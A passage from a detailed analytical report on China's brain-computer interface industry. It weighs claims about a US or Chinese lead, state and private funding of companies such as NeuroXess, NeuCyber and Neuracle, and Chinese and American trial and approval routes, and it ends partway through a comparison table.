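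Tao would dispute the premise as well. He argued in the report by the Science and Technology Commission of Shanghai Municipality that extracting the high-gamma band from an implant's signals helps decode a person's intentions more accurately. He was making a case for getting more out of the signal available at the surface, but he didn't answer the company's point about individual neurons.

Some figures in the Paradromics article are careless. It gives NEO eight contacts in one paragraph and up to 256 channels in another. Its claim that the United States leads in venture investment also now looks doubtful. *Brain-computer interfaces in China* (Kovalev, 2026) cites estimates that Chinese BCI companies raised about $1.08 billion in the first half of 2026, compared with $932 million raised by American start-ups from January to mid-November.

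The company has an interest in both halves of its case. It promotes penetrating electrodes, so it gains if readers judge progress by them. It also wants Medicare to cover new implants sooner, so it gains if American politicians worry about China. It calls Chinese policy "arguably more progressive in its regulatory and administrative coordination", but this praise for a rival country does not go against its interest.

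### "Three years behind"

The most quoted support for an American lead comes from a Chinese executive, Li Yuan, one of the rotating chief executives of NeuCyber, which is affiliated with the Chinese Institute for Brain Research in Beijing. On 19 March 2026, six days after NEO's approval, she spoke to reporters visiting the institute on an organised media tour. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Beijing-backed Brain Chip Firm Says it is 3 years behind Musk's Neuralink* (2026) carries the Reuters account.

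Li's remark was about Beinao-2, one of NeuCyber's two products, but the headline applies it to the whole company. Beinao-2 is a penetrating implant with flexible electrodes, and NeuCyber was still testing it in animals. Li said that its benchmark was Neuralink and that there was "about three years' lag because they have over 20 patients using it already". The other product, Beinao-1, is a mesh of electrodes that sits on the dura, and seven people had it at the time.

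She based the three-year estimate on the number of patients, not the quality of the signal. Beinao-2 still had to finish animal tests and then go through early feasibility trials, and she thought the "real trial" was perhaps two years away. Her estimate therefore describes one device's progress through testing. She did not say that its electrodes were three years behind Neuralink's, or give a figure for China as a whole.

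The estimate has held up reasonably well. In September 2026 Xinhua reported that Beinao-2, now with 512 channels, was due to enter human testing before the end of the year. A first Beinao-2 implant in a patient in December 2026 would come almost three years after Neuralink's first, in January 2024.

Her figure does not apply to other Chinese penetrating implants. StairMed, a Shanghai company, had used one in more than 40 clinical cases by September 2026 and had enrolled all the patients for its multi-hospital trial, according to Jiang's (2026) China Science Daily report, *脑机接口，如何走出应用的“五指山”？*. Another, from Zhiran Medical in Beijing, began its registration trial in May. By Li's measure, the stage of testing, StairMed is well ahead of Beinao-2 and perhaps not far from Neuralink.

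NeuCyber had received about 200 million yuan from the Beijing government, and a company that is partly publicly funded can have reasons to say that it still lags. But few executives volunteer that their best product is years behind, and the stages of testing she listed are easy to check, so I would trust her on Beinao-2.

StairMed's founder, Zhao Zhengtuo, said in September 2025 that the United States "still holds the lead when it comes to full system-level development", according to Semafor's *China advances brain implant technology* (2025). He added that Chinese companies were catching up quickly and led in some areas, which he did not name in the quoted passage. His concession is stronger evidence of an American lead than a remark about a device still in animals, because he was comparing whole systems across two countries and had a competing product to promote.

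A Chinese government think tank described a similar split in November 2026. According to The News International, it said the United States leads in frontier breakthroughs funded by venture capital, while China seeks an advantage in manufacturing and wider clinical use. The think tank also wants continued policy support for Chinese companies, so it has no reason to claim that China has already won.

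### Neither lead counts until patients gain something lasting

Luo Minmin, who directs the institute behind both Beinao devices, has questioned what the race is for. "Now that we can do it, the question is: so what?" he asked at a BCI conference in Beijing on 21 November 2026, according to China Economic Net's *China’s Brain-Computer Interface Ambitions Meet the Test of Reality* (2026).

Luo begins with what patients want. He said a person paralyzed from high in the spine may care more about regaining control of basic bodily functions, or about standing and walking, than about operating a computer mouse. Moving a cursor became the field's standard demonstration partly because it is easy to film and measure, which doesn't mean patients would choose it.

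He also wants companies to show that an implant lets people do things that voice commands and eye-tracking cannot, not merely that it lets them complete a task. This is hard to show for cursor control, because a man who cannot move his arms but can speak may already be able to dictate a message or open a web page. The implant should get credit only for what it adds, and that has to be worth an operation on the head. A patient deciding about surgery has to compare an implant with no implant, and the speeds quoted for Neuralink and NeuroXess only compare one implant with another.

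The China Economic Net article raises further questions about how long a device keeps working, what happens if its performance declines, and how patients will pay for rehabilitation and maintenance as well as surgery. The American commission's staff, despite their worry about China, also write that many implants fail after the first year.

Others in the Chinese industry have reached similar conclusions from their own work. Li Meng, a researcher at the same Shanghai institute as Tao, told a conference there in September that he had dreamed about the Monkey King trapped under a mountain, and that BCIs were in the same position. He said the main obstacle was the lack of uses that patients and customers need. At the same event, Shu Xiaokang, who runs a company that tries to commercialize university BCI research, described algorithms that worked well in development but failed completely in hospital.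 The laboratory data may have come from healthy volunteers, while disease can change a patient's brain signals. A busy ward also has people and machines that a shielded test room does not. Jiang reports both speeches.

Luo has a stake in the comparison because his institute helped develop Beinao-1. More than 44 people had received the device by October 2026, and the team plans to apply for registration in 2027. Luo's test also suits the device. Xinhua describes a man with a severe injury low in the spine who received Beinao-1 together with a spinal cord stimulator. After a year of training, he could walk with a brace and control his bladder and bowels. If the standard is walking and bodily functions, his case looks better than videos of people controlling cursors.

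It may not prove much about the implant, though. The Xinhua article itself warns that some improvements of this kind come from a combination of a BCI, nerve stimulation and long rehabilitation, and that researchers need controlled studies to separate their effects. The man's injury also did not affect his hands, so he had little need of a brain-controlled mouse. People with high neck injuries, the group Luo was talking about, may rank their needs differently.

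Some patients may value a cursor more than Luo suggests. Jiang describes a participant in StairMed's trials, paralysed from high in the spine, who uses the implant for paid work, confirming online orders with customers and checking times and addresses. This is a substantial benefit, but Luo's comparison still applies, because someone might do the same job with voice control, and there is no sign in Jiang's report that anyone tested this.

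### Where the views part

These arguments are more compatible than the headlines suggest. Tao could be right that official backing saved him time, Paradromics could be right that penetrating electrodes read more, and a patient could still be no better off with an implant than with a good eye-tracker. But some disagreements remain, and evidence can settle some of them.

One open question is what state support changes. Tao and Peng credit it with speeding up the work, but a government can also back companies that were already moving fast. Evidence of which delays it removed, and for whom, would help distinguish the two. Another question is how much surface electrodes can read. Paradromics expects them to reach a limit well short of full arm control, while NeuroXess is built on the belief that the surface signal is good enough for what patients need.

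Peng and Paradromics disagree about whether approval gives patients access. Peng expects national insurance coverage to follow approval quickly, but Paradromics replies that patients still have no insurer to pay for the device. Luo asks whether the benefit lasts and exceeds what simpler aids offer, a question that applies equally to Chinese and American implants.

The last disagreement is over who controls the data. Paradromics expects NEO's commercial use to give China patient records that could shape the next generation of devices, and the commission's staff count China's lack of specific rules on brain data as a competitive advantage. For patients, Axios notes, it is unclear who controls the recordings or whether existing American privacy law covers them. A rule that lets patients withhold their data could protect them but also slow the improvement of the decoders they rely on.

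## What the Chinese state plans and pays for

News reports call several Chinese BCI companies "state-backed", but the support varies widely. NeuCyber received cash from a city government. NeuroXess has state investment funds among its shareholders, but the earliest ones identified in reports joined in October 2026, eight months after the Financial Times article. Both companies also benefit from a national policy that calls for officials across the country to help the industry, though most of those officials seem to have to find the money themselves.

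### The seven-agency plan

The main national policy is the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology's *Implementation Opinions on Promoting the Innovative Development of the Brain-Computer Interface Industry* (2025), available in English from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Six other bodies issued it with the ministry: the National Development and Reform Commission (which draws up economic plans), the Ministry of Education, the National Health Commission, the commission that oversees state-owned companies, the Chinese Academy of Sciences and the NMPA. Huld's *China's Brain-Computer Interface Industry* dates the policy to 20 July 2025 and wrongly lists the science ministry as an issuer. It was made public on 7 August, according to Wang's *Guideline draws road map for BCI tech* (2025).

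By 2027 the seven bodies want breakthroughs in key technologies, with electrodes, chips and complete devices that perform at "internationally advanced levels". They also want two or three industrial clusters, an initial system of standards, and faster adoption in factories, healthcare and consumer products. By 2030 they want two or three "globally influential leading enterprises" and a group of smaller specialist firms.

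Clusters are easy to count, but these targets include no criteria for judging whether an electrode is advanced or a company is influential. An implant could do well on one measure, such as speed, and badly on another, such as safety or number of contacts, so officials will have a lot of room to declare success.

According to Huld's summary, the measures start with components: implantable electrodes for different brain regions, better materials and packaging, decoding software, and low-power chips that handle many channels. Such a chip could let NeuroXess expand its implant beyond 64 channels. Chips are also a known weakness for China. Ming Dong of Tianjin University has pointed to the country's heavy dependence on imported chips for recording EEG and its shortage of original interface designs.

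The finished products on the list include implants, deep brain stimulators, cochlear implants, and wearable headsets, glasses and earpieces. The list also includes precise surgical robots, which Neuralink already has. Officials also want sites for testing and pilot production, and demonstration projects in rehabilitation, consumer goods and industrial safety. Much of this has little to do with paralysis, so a company could get help under the plan without making an implant.

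Huld's summary includes no budget. The ministry addressed the document to provincial and city authorities, large companies owned by the central government, and the institutes of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, all of which have their own money. The NHSA, the health insurance agency, is not among the issuers, so Peng's claim that China prepares payment rules alongside technical standards needs other evidence.

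### The five-year plan

In March 2026 the government published its fifteenth five-year plan, for 2026 to 2030. According to the Reuters account in Asharq Al-Awsat, the plan made BCIs a core future industry, alongside quantum technology, nuclear fusion and embodied AI (AI that controls robots and other machines). Platt counts six such industries and says this is the first five-year plan to list BCIs among them.

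A place on the list gives officials and the managers of state funds a reason to spend on BCIs, and probably some protection from blame if an investment fails, though it brings no money by itself. When Shenzhen Capital Group, which the city of Shenzhen controls, explained why it had invested in NeuroXess, it mentioned the plan and also praised the company's engineering and clinical work, according to *脑虎科技完成7亿元B轮融资，中国首款半侵入式脑机接口进入三类医疗器械注册临床* (2026), a report on the Phoenix news site (凤凰网).

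The central government also pays for research directly. In March 2026 the National Natural Science Foundation of China invited companies as well as universities and institutes to apply to the national brain science programme (国家自然科学基金委员会, 2026). It will normally fund one project on each topic, and every project must end by December 2030. NeuroXess had existed long enough to apply, but it does not seem to have announced a grant.

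### Local plans and Shanghai's Neuro Space

Several local governments acted before the national ministries did. Guangdong included BCIs in a plan for future industries in September 2024, Beijing and Shanghai published BCI plans in January 2025, and Sichuan followed in May. The ministries approved this competition in their national document that summer, after it had already started. By June 2026 more than 20 cities had joined, according to *被赣江新区产业政策吸引 又一脑机接口头部企业落户江西* (2026), a report in the Jiangxi newspaper Information Daily.

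Sichuan's targets are the most specific in Huld's summary. The province wants to register three invasive and five non-invasive products by 2027, and to perform 3,000 invasive BCI operations a year by 2030, far more than are performed now. Neuracle, which makes the approved NEO implant, reported eight implantations between the start of sales in July 2026 and late September, according to 吕's *国资联合领投脑虎科技7亿元B轮融资，脑机接口企业加码临床与量产*.

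Shanghai plans to lead the country in the clinical use of semi-invasive BCIs by 2027 and to have BCI products in wide clinical use by 2030. NEO and NeuroXess's sheet are both semi-invasive, so the city's own companies were well placed to meet the 2027 target. When the city published the plan, Huashan Hospital had already laid NeuroXess sheets on the brains of two epilepsy patients.

Neuro Space, a cluster of BCI companies in the southwest of the city, is the main physical result. Shanghai Municipal Government's *Shanghai launches China's first brain-computer interface hub* (2025) describes its launch in June 2025, when the Minhang district government, the state-owned developer Lingang Group, Shanghai State-owned Capital Investment and Huashan Hospital signed a cooperation agreement. The launch also included dedicated policies and a set of industry funds.

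This arrangement gives a small company access to land, money and patients. Huashan is especially useful because its surgeons have already worked on several of these devices. Wu Zehan, a neurosurgeon there who has taken part in trials for many BCI companies, said in China Daily's *Shanghai gears up to sharpen BCI edge* that doctors know which devices suit which patients and can tell engineers what patients need. The drawback is that a hospital with a stake in the cluster's success also produces much of the evidence on whether the devices work.

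By July 2026 companies had taken 60 per cent of the office space. Shanghai Hongqiao International Central Business District's *Hongqiao brain-computer interface cluster unveils new innovations* (2026) reports the area as 25,000 square metres, with 52 BCI-related companies and 22 incubators. The original may have meant 22 firms in incubation, since 22 incubators would be unusually many for 52 companies. According to China Daily, one incubator, Synlinx, has brought in or supported 25 companies since it arrived in July 2025. Together these companies have raised more than 1 billion yuan, though some may have raised part of it before they joined.

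Gu Yaoqiang, who chairs the company that manages the Neuro Space business park, wants its tenants to achieve major technical breakthroughs and medical applications in 2027 and 2028. By 2030 he wants the park to have ten industry leaders and five to ten products on the market. The national plan's goal is two or three leaders in the whole country, so he is presumably using the word more loosely.

China Daily names two tenants that make implants, Neuracle and Mindtrix. Mindtrix is developing a system to restore sight and expects to sell it from 2030 or 2031. NeuroXess does not appear in the article, so Neuro Space is better evidence of how Shanghai helps the industry than of what it has given NeuroXess.

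### What "state-backed" means for each company

NeuCyber fits the label best, with 200 million yuan from the Beijing government. The city also funds NeuCyber's parent body, the Chinese Institute for Brain Research. Platt puts the institute's public funding at $29 million in its first year, with $65 million a year planned after that. Reuters converts NeuCyber's 200 million yuan to the same $29 million, so adding the two figures may count the same money twice.

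Reuters describes Neuracle as a private company. The state has still helped it in other ways, since NEO came out of Tsinghua, a public university, and the company has a site in Neuro Space. In June 2026, the Shanghai stock exchange accepted Neuracle's application to list its shares.

BrainCo, the maker of wearable devices, is at the private end of the funding range. Dou (2026) reports in *China's BrainCo Raises USD286 Million* that the company raised 2 billion yuan in January 2026. The round was led by IDG Capital, a private equity firm, and Walden International, which Intel's chief executive Lip-Bu Tan founded. National policy may have made those investors more confident, but this was not state money.

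NeuroXess falls in between, and its position has changed. It had raised about $15 million by its Pre-Series A round. In 2022, Zhongping Capital led a Series A round that raised several hundred million yuan from investors including Sequoia China and Shanda, according to Qian's *陈天桥押注！两家中国脑机接口公司官宣“超级工厂”计划* (2026). Sequoia China and Shanda are private, but it is not clear where Zhongping's money comes from. NeuroXess then announced no further round for four years.

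NeuroXess's best-known investors were private when the first patient received the implant in October 2025, and they still were in February 2026, when Tao credited official backing with saving him time. Unless the company had unannounced state shareholders, he was probably talking about other kinds of help. NeuroXess uses a laboratory at a state research institute and surgeons at a public hospital, and both would be expensive to replace. The company has not published a figure for grants or free premises, so outsiders cannot tell how much this support is worth.

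### The October 2026 round

On 28 October 2026, NeuroXess announced a Series B round of 700 million yuan, or roughly $100 million, led by SDIC Juli, Shenzhen Capital Group and Qinzhi Capital. The first two are state-controlled. SDIC Juli is part of the group around the State Development and Investment Corporation, which the central government owns. Qinzhi appears to be a private manager, though private managers in China often invest public money too.

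The other new investors are also a mix of state and private. Jiangxi Financial Holding belongs to Jiangxi province, and Huangpu Investment is probably the investment company of a Shanghai district. IDG Capital and Costone Capital are private. SMIC, a chipmaker with large state shareholders, set up China Fortune-Tech Capital, which also invested. Two earlier investors, Shanda and Zhongping, took part again. NeuroXess has not disclosed how much each investor contributed, so the state's share of the 700 million yuan is unknown. 吕's headline that state capital jointly led the round is fair as long as readers don't take it to mean that the state provided all the money.

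State investors also came in after some of the risk had gone. By October, a patient had used the NeuroXess implant for months, the company had a place in special review, and a registration trial was under way. Money invested at that stage pays for expansion, which matters, but it cannot have produced the earlier results that attracted the investors.

The company plans to spend the money on the trial and the application for approval, a factory, and new products. These include better speech decoding, an implant for vision, and work on combining BCIs with AI. In an early demonstration of this combination in September 2026, a paralysed participant wore AI glasses that recognised nearby devices, such as a bed or a light, and used the implant to confirm which one to operate.

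### A factory for 10,000 systems

The factory is in Ganjiang New Area, a development zone in Jiangxi. NeuroXess broke ground in January 2026 and plans 14,300 square metres of space. TechNode reports a planned capacity of 10,000 systems a year, while Chinese reports use the looser phrase 万套级 ("on the scale of ten thousand sets").

In March 2026 the Jiangxi zone said it planned a 300 million yuan fund for the BCI industry. Information Daily also describes a mix of grants and equity investment, vouchers for innovation and rehabilitation, faster testing and review, and a network of hospitals. The zone's officials visited 116 companies before designing these measures. It is unclear which of them NeuroXess has used. Construction began two months before the fund was announced, so the fund cannot have first attracted the company unless officials had promised the money privately.

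Chinese local governments often invest in companies that agree to build in their area. Jiangxi's provincial investment group bought a stake in NeuroXess nine months after work on the factory began, which is consistent with this practice, but no report says that either was a condition of the other.

The planned capacity of ten thousand is very large for a company with nothing approved for sale. Neuracle, which has an approved implant, had sold 13 systems by late September and reported more than 70 orders, some of them only expressions of interest. The planned capacity is over a hundred times that number of orders. Neuracle also seems more cautious about production. Of the money from its share listing, it now plans to spend 174 million yuan on manufacturing, down from 410 million, and 1.776 billion on BCI research, up from 1.54 billion.

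NeuroXess needs a production line before approval to make devices for its trial and show regulators that it can make them consistently, but it does not need one this big. The company expected production to start in the second half of 2026, but at the end of October 吕 still listed the start of production as something to watch for. NeuroXess says it will bring the implant into large-scale medical use within two years, which would require quick approval and far more demand than Neuracle has found so far.

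### The brain science fund is probably a tenth of the reported size

Reports give two incompatible sizes for the brain science fund that Peng's interviewer cited. In the earliest report found, the state broadcaster CGTN (2025) wrote on 30 December that organisers had unveiled an "11.6-billion-yuan (about $165 million)" fund at a BCI expo in Shenzhen. At the exchange rate at the time, $165 million was only about 1.16 billion yuan. Park repeated both numbers in February.

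The smaller size is much more likely. Chinese counts large sums in units of 100 million (亿), so a Chinese announcement of 1.16 billion yuan would read 11.6亿. An English writer can easily mistranslate that as "11.6 billion" while taking the dollar figure from a correct conversion. The 11.6 billion yuan figure could also be right, with the decimal point misplaced in the dollar figure.

This second explanation is hard to believe given the size of other local funds. An agenda from Shenzhen's science and technology bureau, 深圳市科技创新局, lists the expo in Guangming district. That district's six seed funds total 880 million yuan, according to 南方日报's *50亿元！大湾区规模最大央地合作AI基金落地* (2026). In December 2026 the district signed a 5 billion yuan AI fund with a state-owned conglomerate, which the newspaper called the largest AI fund of its kind in the region. A brain science fund more than twice that size would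 have been big news a year earlier, and worth about eight times what all Chinese BCI start-ups raised in 2025. The Chinese announcement would confirm the figure, but it has not been found, so 1.16 billion yuan remains a well-supported guess.

Some of the 1.16 billion would be private money, since CGTN describes a fund that uses government investment to attract private capital. The fund covers companies from early research to commercial sale. CGTN does not say how much investors had paid in by the time of the expo.

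### How much money has gone into the industry

Chinese BCI start-ups raised more than 1.45 billion yuan in at least 24 funding rounds in 2025, according to a think-tank report cited in China Daily's *Policy, venture capital powering commercial rollouts* (2026). They passed that total in the first three months of 2026. BrainCo's 2 billion yuan was enough to pass it alone, so the increase does not by itself show that investment rose across the industry.

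Platt puts the total for the first half of 2026 at 6.47 billion yuan, more than four times the total for all of 2025. She converts this to about $890 million, but at the exchange rate in China Daily's article it would be closer to $950 million. Kovalev gives a higher figure for the same period, $1.08 billion, possibly because the two counted different companies and funding rounds.

BrainCo accounts for nearly a third of Platt's total. Its devices need no surgery, so we can learn little about implants from that part of the increase. StairMed, which makes a penetrating implant, raised 500 million yuan in the spring and more than 1.1 billion within a year. NeuroXess's October round came too late to be included in the total.

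None of these totals separates state from private money. Platt describes hers as private capital, but it probably includes some state money, because state funds such as Shenzhen Capital Group invest through ordinary venture rounds. Private investors led BrainCo's round, but there is no information on who led the rounds that make up most of the remaining 4.5 billion yuan. The totals also leave out support provided outside funding rounds, such as researchers' salaries at public institutes, surgeons' time and cheap space.

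The consultancy CCID put the Chinese brain-computer interface market at 3.2 billion yuan in 2024, with 82 per cent of it in non-invasive devices, according to Huld. In six months of 2026, investors put in about twice that year's total sales.

### Many companies, few finished medical products

An industry alliance and the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government research institute, published new counts of BCI companies in November 2026. According to China Economic Net, they found 1,175 worldwide. The regions around Beijing, Shanghai and the Pearl River Delta had 390 of them, or 77.4 per cent of China's total. That implies China has about 500 BCI companies, a little over 40 per cent of the world's.

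The share depends heavily on what counts as a BCI company. *2026AI脑机接口全球挑战赛在深圳光明正式启动* (陈, 2026) reports that Guangming district alone claims more than 90 firms in brain science and BCIs, while CCID counted only 80 key BCI companies in all of Guangdong province in 2024. Growth may explain some of the difference, but Guangming also has a reason to count generously if it wants to look like a centre for the industry.

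The November report warned that much of the medical BCI sector was still in research, clinical trials or regulatory review, and that non-medical uses were at an early stage. Several Chinese scientists worry that funding is growing faster than the supply of new ideas. Wang Shouyan, a professor at Fudan University in Shanghai, told China Daily that the country's BCI start-ups are too alike and lack original technology. In the Chinese Academy of Sciences' *Keeping BCI Fast, not Frenzied, with a Strong Innovation Ecosystem* (2026), Luo Qingming, president of Hainan University, credits policy and investment with recent progress but warns against overheating.

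Gestala, the ultrasound company Peng started after leaving NeuroXess, is an example of what worries them. In June 2026 it opened a factory of more than 16,000 square metres in Chengdu, larger than the one NeuroXess is building. The company was about six months old and had not published details of a product or a clinical trial. Peng said it might take another two or three years to deliver medical devices in bulk.

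## How trial and approval rules affect speed

No company can sell a brain implant until a regulator accepts the evidence that it is safe and useful. NeuroXess has moved quickly towards approval. The first patient received the company's fully implanted device at the end of October 2025, and the registration trial began about eight months later. Neuralink took almost three years to go from its first patient to permission for the equivalent American trial.

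China's rules probably account for part of the gap in speed. But most of them apply to every new medical device and predate the 2025 national BCI plan, so their effect isn't evidence that the plan sped up NeuroXess.

### Early tests in hospitals

A Chinese hospital can test a treatment on patients purely for research, with no plan to register a product, in what officials call an investigator-initiated study. NeuroXess's exploratory cases fit this description, although public accounts rarely name the legal route. In one case at Huashan in late 2024, a volunteer trained with a Mandarin speech decoder for nine days, according to IT之家's *全球首款：脑虎科技“三全”言语脑机接口启动GCP注册临床，全植入内置电池、无线充电* (2026).

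The national rules for investigator-initiated studies, in force since October 2024, put the hospital in charge. The lead researcher submits a study plan and declares any conflicts of interest, and the hospital reviews the science and the ethics separately. If the study involves an intervention, such as implanting electrodes, the scientific panel should normally include experts from outside the hospital. The hospital must reject a study if the preparation is poor, the funding is insufficient, or the risks are more than its staff can control. If it approves the study, it must enter it in a national database, which makes the details public.

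These steps do not include a decision by the NMPA, whereas an American company needs the FDA's permission even for its first patient. Staff at the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology cite investigator-initiated studies and faster recruitment as reasons developers take their trials to China and Australia.

Chinese hospitals in a multi-site study can also save time by choosing to rely on the lead hospital's reviews. The commission's staff want Congress to go further and require a single central ethics review for multi-site American BCI trials.

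The written rules give patients in these studies several protections. Patients must be free to refuse to take part. The hospital cannot charge them for the research and has to cover their reasonable expenses. It must record and report harm, stop the study if a serious safety risk appears, and compensate anyone the study injures. If a study ends early, the hospital needs a plan for the people already in it. Provincial health officials can order a hospital to suspend its research.

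The protections are general, written as much for drugs and psychotherapy as for surgery. They don't settle who must maintain or remove an implant years after a study ends, a serious question for someone with a battery in the chest and electrodes under the skull. Tu found that researchers have little data from removed implants, and proposed tracking each patient from before the operation until the device is no longer in use.

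The hospital's independence also matters a great deal, and Huashan's is in doubt because of its ties to NeuroXess and Neuro Space. The outside experts on the scientific panel are a partial safeguard.

Article 12 of the 2024 rules requires studies of surgery to use approved devices within their approved uses, but NeuroXess's implant had no approval in October 2025. Ethics rules from 2023 cover tests of new products in people, so Chinese officials clearly expect such tests, but ethics review does not itself permit the use of an unapproved device. Public accounts of the October operation do not explain how Huashan dealt with Article 12.

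China's review requirements for clinical research predate the BCI plan. Rules from October 2014, seven years before NeuroXess was founded, required hospitals that ran clinical research, including research on devices, to set up a research committee and an ethics committee. A later trial version of the current rules required scientific and ethical review of every study.

### What special review requires

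NeuroXess announced on 21 July 2026 that its implant had entered special review, Qi reported that day. Nexithon Technologies dates the entry to late June, which may be when the regulator made its decision. July is the safer date because Qi was reporting the company's own statement.

The regulator introduced the route in 2014 under a trial procedure, and a revised procedure took effect in December 2018. To qualify, a company must hold a Chinese patent on the device's core technology, or have acquired the rights to one, and must apply within five years of the patent's grant. A pending patent application can also count if it is public and an official search finds the technology new and inventive.

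The company must also have finished its early research, with complete and traceable data, and have a nearly final product design. The device must work on a principle that is new in China and be technically among the best in the world. It must also improve fundamentally on similar products in performance or safety, and have clear value for patients.

When NeuroXess applied, any patent granted since its founding in late 2021 was still within the five-year limit. The requirement for a settled design is harder for a young company to meet, because changing the electrodes or battery later could mean repeating tests.

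Because a device's principle must be new to China, companies have a reason to describe their devices narrowly. Shanghai Municipal Government's *Shanghai's BCI pioneers forge distinct paths to decode the brain* (2025) called StairMed's implant the first invasive BCI to enter special review. NeuroXess calls its own the first flexible subdural one. Both descriptions can be true, but they don't help much in judging which company is ahead.

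A company admitted to the procedure gets a named contact official, advice from an early stage, and priority at each step. The rules do not allow lower standards or fewer steps in exchange. Li Xiaojian, a professor who founded another BCI company, told Qi that the route bypasses routine evaluation. If he meant that a device skips part of the evaluation, his claim conflicts with the text of the procedure.

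Devices that won approval this way in 2024 took an average of 180 days, about half the usual time, according to Platt. She compares this with just over 300 days for the fastest American reviews. The figures support the claim that Chinese reviews are quicker, but the comparison is rough. The Chinese average covers all kinds of innovative devices, few of which are likely to have been as new or risky as a brain implant. It is also unclear whether either figure includes the time companies spend answering reviewers' questions, which can be long.

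Even if special review is as fast as stated, it would save NeuroXess only about six months compared with an ordinary Chinese review, and about four compared with a fast American one. These savings are modest because developing an implant takes many years. They are also still to come, since NeuroXess has not announced that it has applied for approval. The company may already have received useful advice about the trial through special review, but that cannot explain how it reached the trial so soon.

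### The registration trial

A registration trial has stricter rules than a hospital study. Under standards that took effect in May 2022, it needs an ethics committee's consent and must take place at hospitals registered as trial sites. The expected benefits must outweigh the risks. For high-risk devices on an official list, the company also needs the NMPA's permission before starting the trial, and only qualified top-grade hospitals can take part. It is unclear from reports of the NeuroXess launch whether the company's implant is on the list.

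The trial began at Huashan on 7 July 2026, with Mao Ying as lead investigator. 凤凰网 reports that nearly 20 hospitals are taking part, while Nexithon Technologies reports 15. The higher number comes from coverage of the company's October announcement and may include hospitals that joined later.

The trial will test whether the implant is safe and whether it can compensate for lost arm and hand function in people whose four limbs are paralysed by a neck injury, IT之家 reported in July. If it succeeds, the NMPA will probably approve the implant only for that use. It will not be deciding on the broader uses the company has demonstrated, such as playing *Mario Kart* and shopping online.

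NeuroXess has not said in these announcements how many people it will enrol, how long it will follow them, or what result would count as success. Those details would show how demanding the trial is. For example, a target for grip strength after three months is much easier to meet than one for independence at home after two years.

Few people had lived with the complete system when the trial started. Based on the company's running total of cases, at most seven people could have had it by July 2026. Neuralink had more than 30 participants before the FDA let it begin the equivalent trial.

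Part of NeuroXess's speed came from starting its main trial with less long-term evidence. That is not necessarily reckless, since companies use trials to collect such evidence and the surgery borrows heavily from deep brain stimulation. But it moves some of the uncertainty into the trial, where a problem with the chest unit or the wire in the neck could affect patients at many hospitals at once. Li, who runs a Chinese BCI company and had little reason to favor American projects, told Qi that they advance more slowly but put more weight on verified clinical results.

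On 8 December 2026, NeuroXess announced a second registration trial, again led by Mao's team, for a version of the implant that decodes speech. IT之家 reports that it is meant mainly for people who have severe difficulty speaking after a stroke or similar illness, and that hospitals in Shanghai, Jiangxi, Jiangsu and Tianjin are involved.

### The June 2026 rules and the final decision

A week before the first trial began, the NMPA published principles for classifying and naming BCI devices. According to *NMPA rolls out guiding principles for brain-computer interface devices* (Wang, 2026), a medical BCI must measure signals from the central nervous system and decode them in real time, so that the patient and an external device can interact. China Briefing, a business advisory site, adds that this excludes devices that only record or only stimulate, and gaming products that make no medical claims.

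China sorts medical devices into three classes by risk. Every implanted BCI now falls into Class III, the highest, and so do most wearable ones. The exception is wearable equipment for regaining movement after a stroke, which can go into Class II if it does not use AI to work out what the patient intends. Equipment that does use AI this way stays in Class III, because misreading the patient's intention could cause an injury.

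The change helps companies that make worn devices more than it helps NeuroXess. An implant under the skull was always likely to be placed in the highest class, and NEO had won approval in March without the new principles. NeuroXess gained some certainty about what to call its device and how the regulator would treat it, but it must have prepared a trial at so many hospitals well before 30 June.

Once the trial finishes, the company can apply to sell the implant. Under registration rules from 2021, the NMPA's evaluation centre examines the technical evidence, and the agency then decides whether the device is safe, effective and of consistent quality. Quality includes manufacturing, so a good trial result would not be enough if the Jiangxi factory could not make every unit to the same standard.

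NeuroXess wants the implant in wide medical use by October 2028. If its review takes the average 180 days, the company has to apply by about April 2028 for approval by then, which would leave no time to build up sales. A trial that followed every patient for two years could not meet the April deadline. The company may be planning to apply with shorter-term results, which regulators sometimes accept if follow-up continues after approval.

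### The American route

The FDA has no separate route for BCIs. A company first gets permission for an early feasibility study, in which a few people receive a device that may still change. Paradromics got this permission for its speech implant in November 2025. Its first participant, a Michigan woman who can no longer speak clearly because of motor neurone disease, received the implant in June 2026, and doctors will follow her for six years, according to The Next Web's *Neuralink finally has a real rival*.

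Seven months passed between the FDA's permission and that operation, so regulatory review was not the only delay. In October 2026 Paradromics announced that the FDA had dropped a requirement that participants live within four hours' drive of one of the study's three centres. The company can now recruit nationwide. For a small study of a rare condition, a shortage of suitable patients nearby may matter as much as the speed of regulatory review.

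Breakthrough designation is the nearest American equivalent of special review. Platt explains that it brings priority in the queue, senior reviewers and more frequent meetings, which can reveal flaws in a trial's design months before a rejection would. Neither program lowers the standard of evidence. Neuralink holds two breakthrough designations, one for restoring speech and one for restoring sight.

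The next stage is the pivotal trial. On 25 November 2026 Neuralink announced that the FDA had cleared it to start one, called LINK, the first in the United States for an implanted BCI. People with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), the most common form of motor neurone disease, may be eligible. Silverman notes that the announcement did not give the number of participants or an end date, and that permission to run the trial is not approval of the implant. Participants will have check-ups for up to 24 months, according to AiSeek's *Neuralink gains FDA approval for first pivotal brain‑computer implant trial* (2026), an automated news summary.

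LINK and the NeuroXess trial will be hard to compare directly. A neck injury is usually stable after the first year or two, so a patient who regains hand function has probably gained it from the device and the training. ALS gets worse over time, so a Neuralink user with ALS might do well just to keep the same level of control.

A company with good pivotal results then applies for premarket approval, the FDA's most demanding review. The commission's staff expect this to take 12 to 18 months for a new kind of implanted BCI, while Platt gives an average of just over 300 days. Platt's figure is for the best case, and the staff want the FDA to change its rules, so the true wait could fall anywhere between the two estimates. Either way, Neuralink is unlikely to have approval before 2028, and approval will come later if the FDA waits for the full 24 months of results.

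In April 2026 the FDA and the agency that runs Medicare announced RAPID, a joint programme that could cut the gap between US approval and national insurance coverage from about a year to as little as two months. The commission's staff want the agencies to include BCIs in it explicitly.

### Where eight devices stood in late 2026

*Brain-computer interfaces are here but long road ahead* (Alexander, June 2026) said that the most advanced companies were moving from feasibility studies to pivotal trials. By the end of the year, the Chinese companies among them had progressed further.

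| Device | Recording position | People implanted | Stage reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| NEO (Neuracle, China) | Epidural | About three dozen in trials, and 8 after sales began, by late September 2026 | Approved in March 2026 |
| StairMed (China) | Penetrating | More than 40 clinical cases by September 2026 | Registration trial, all patients enrolled |
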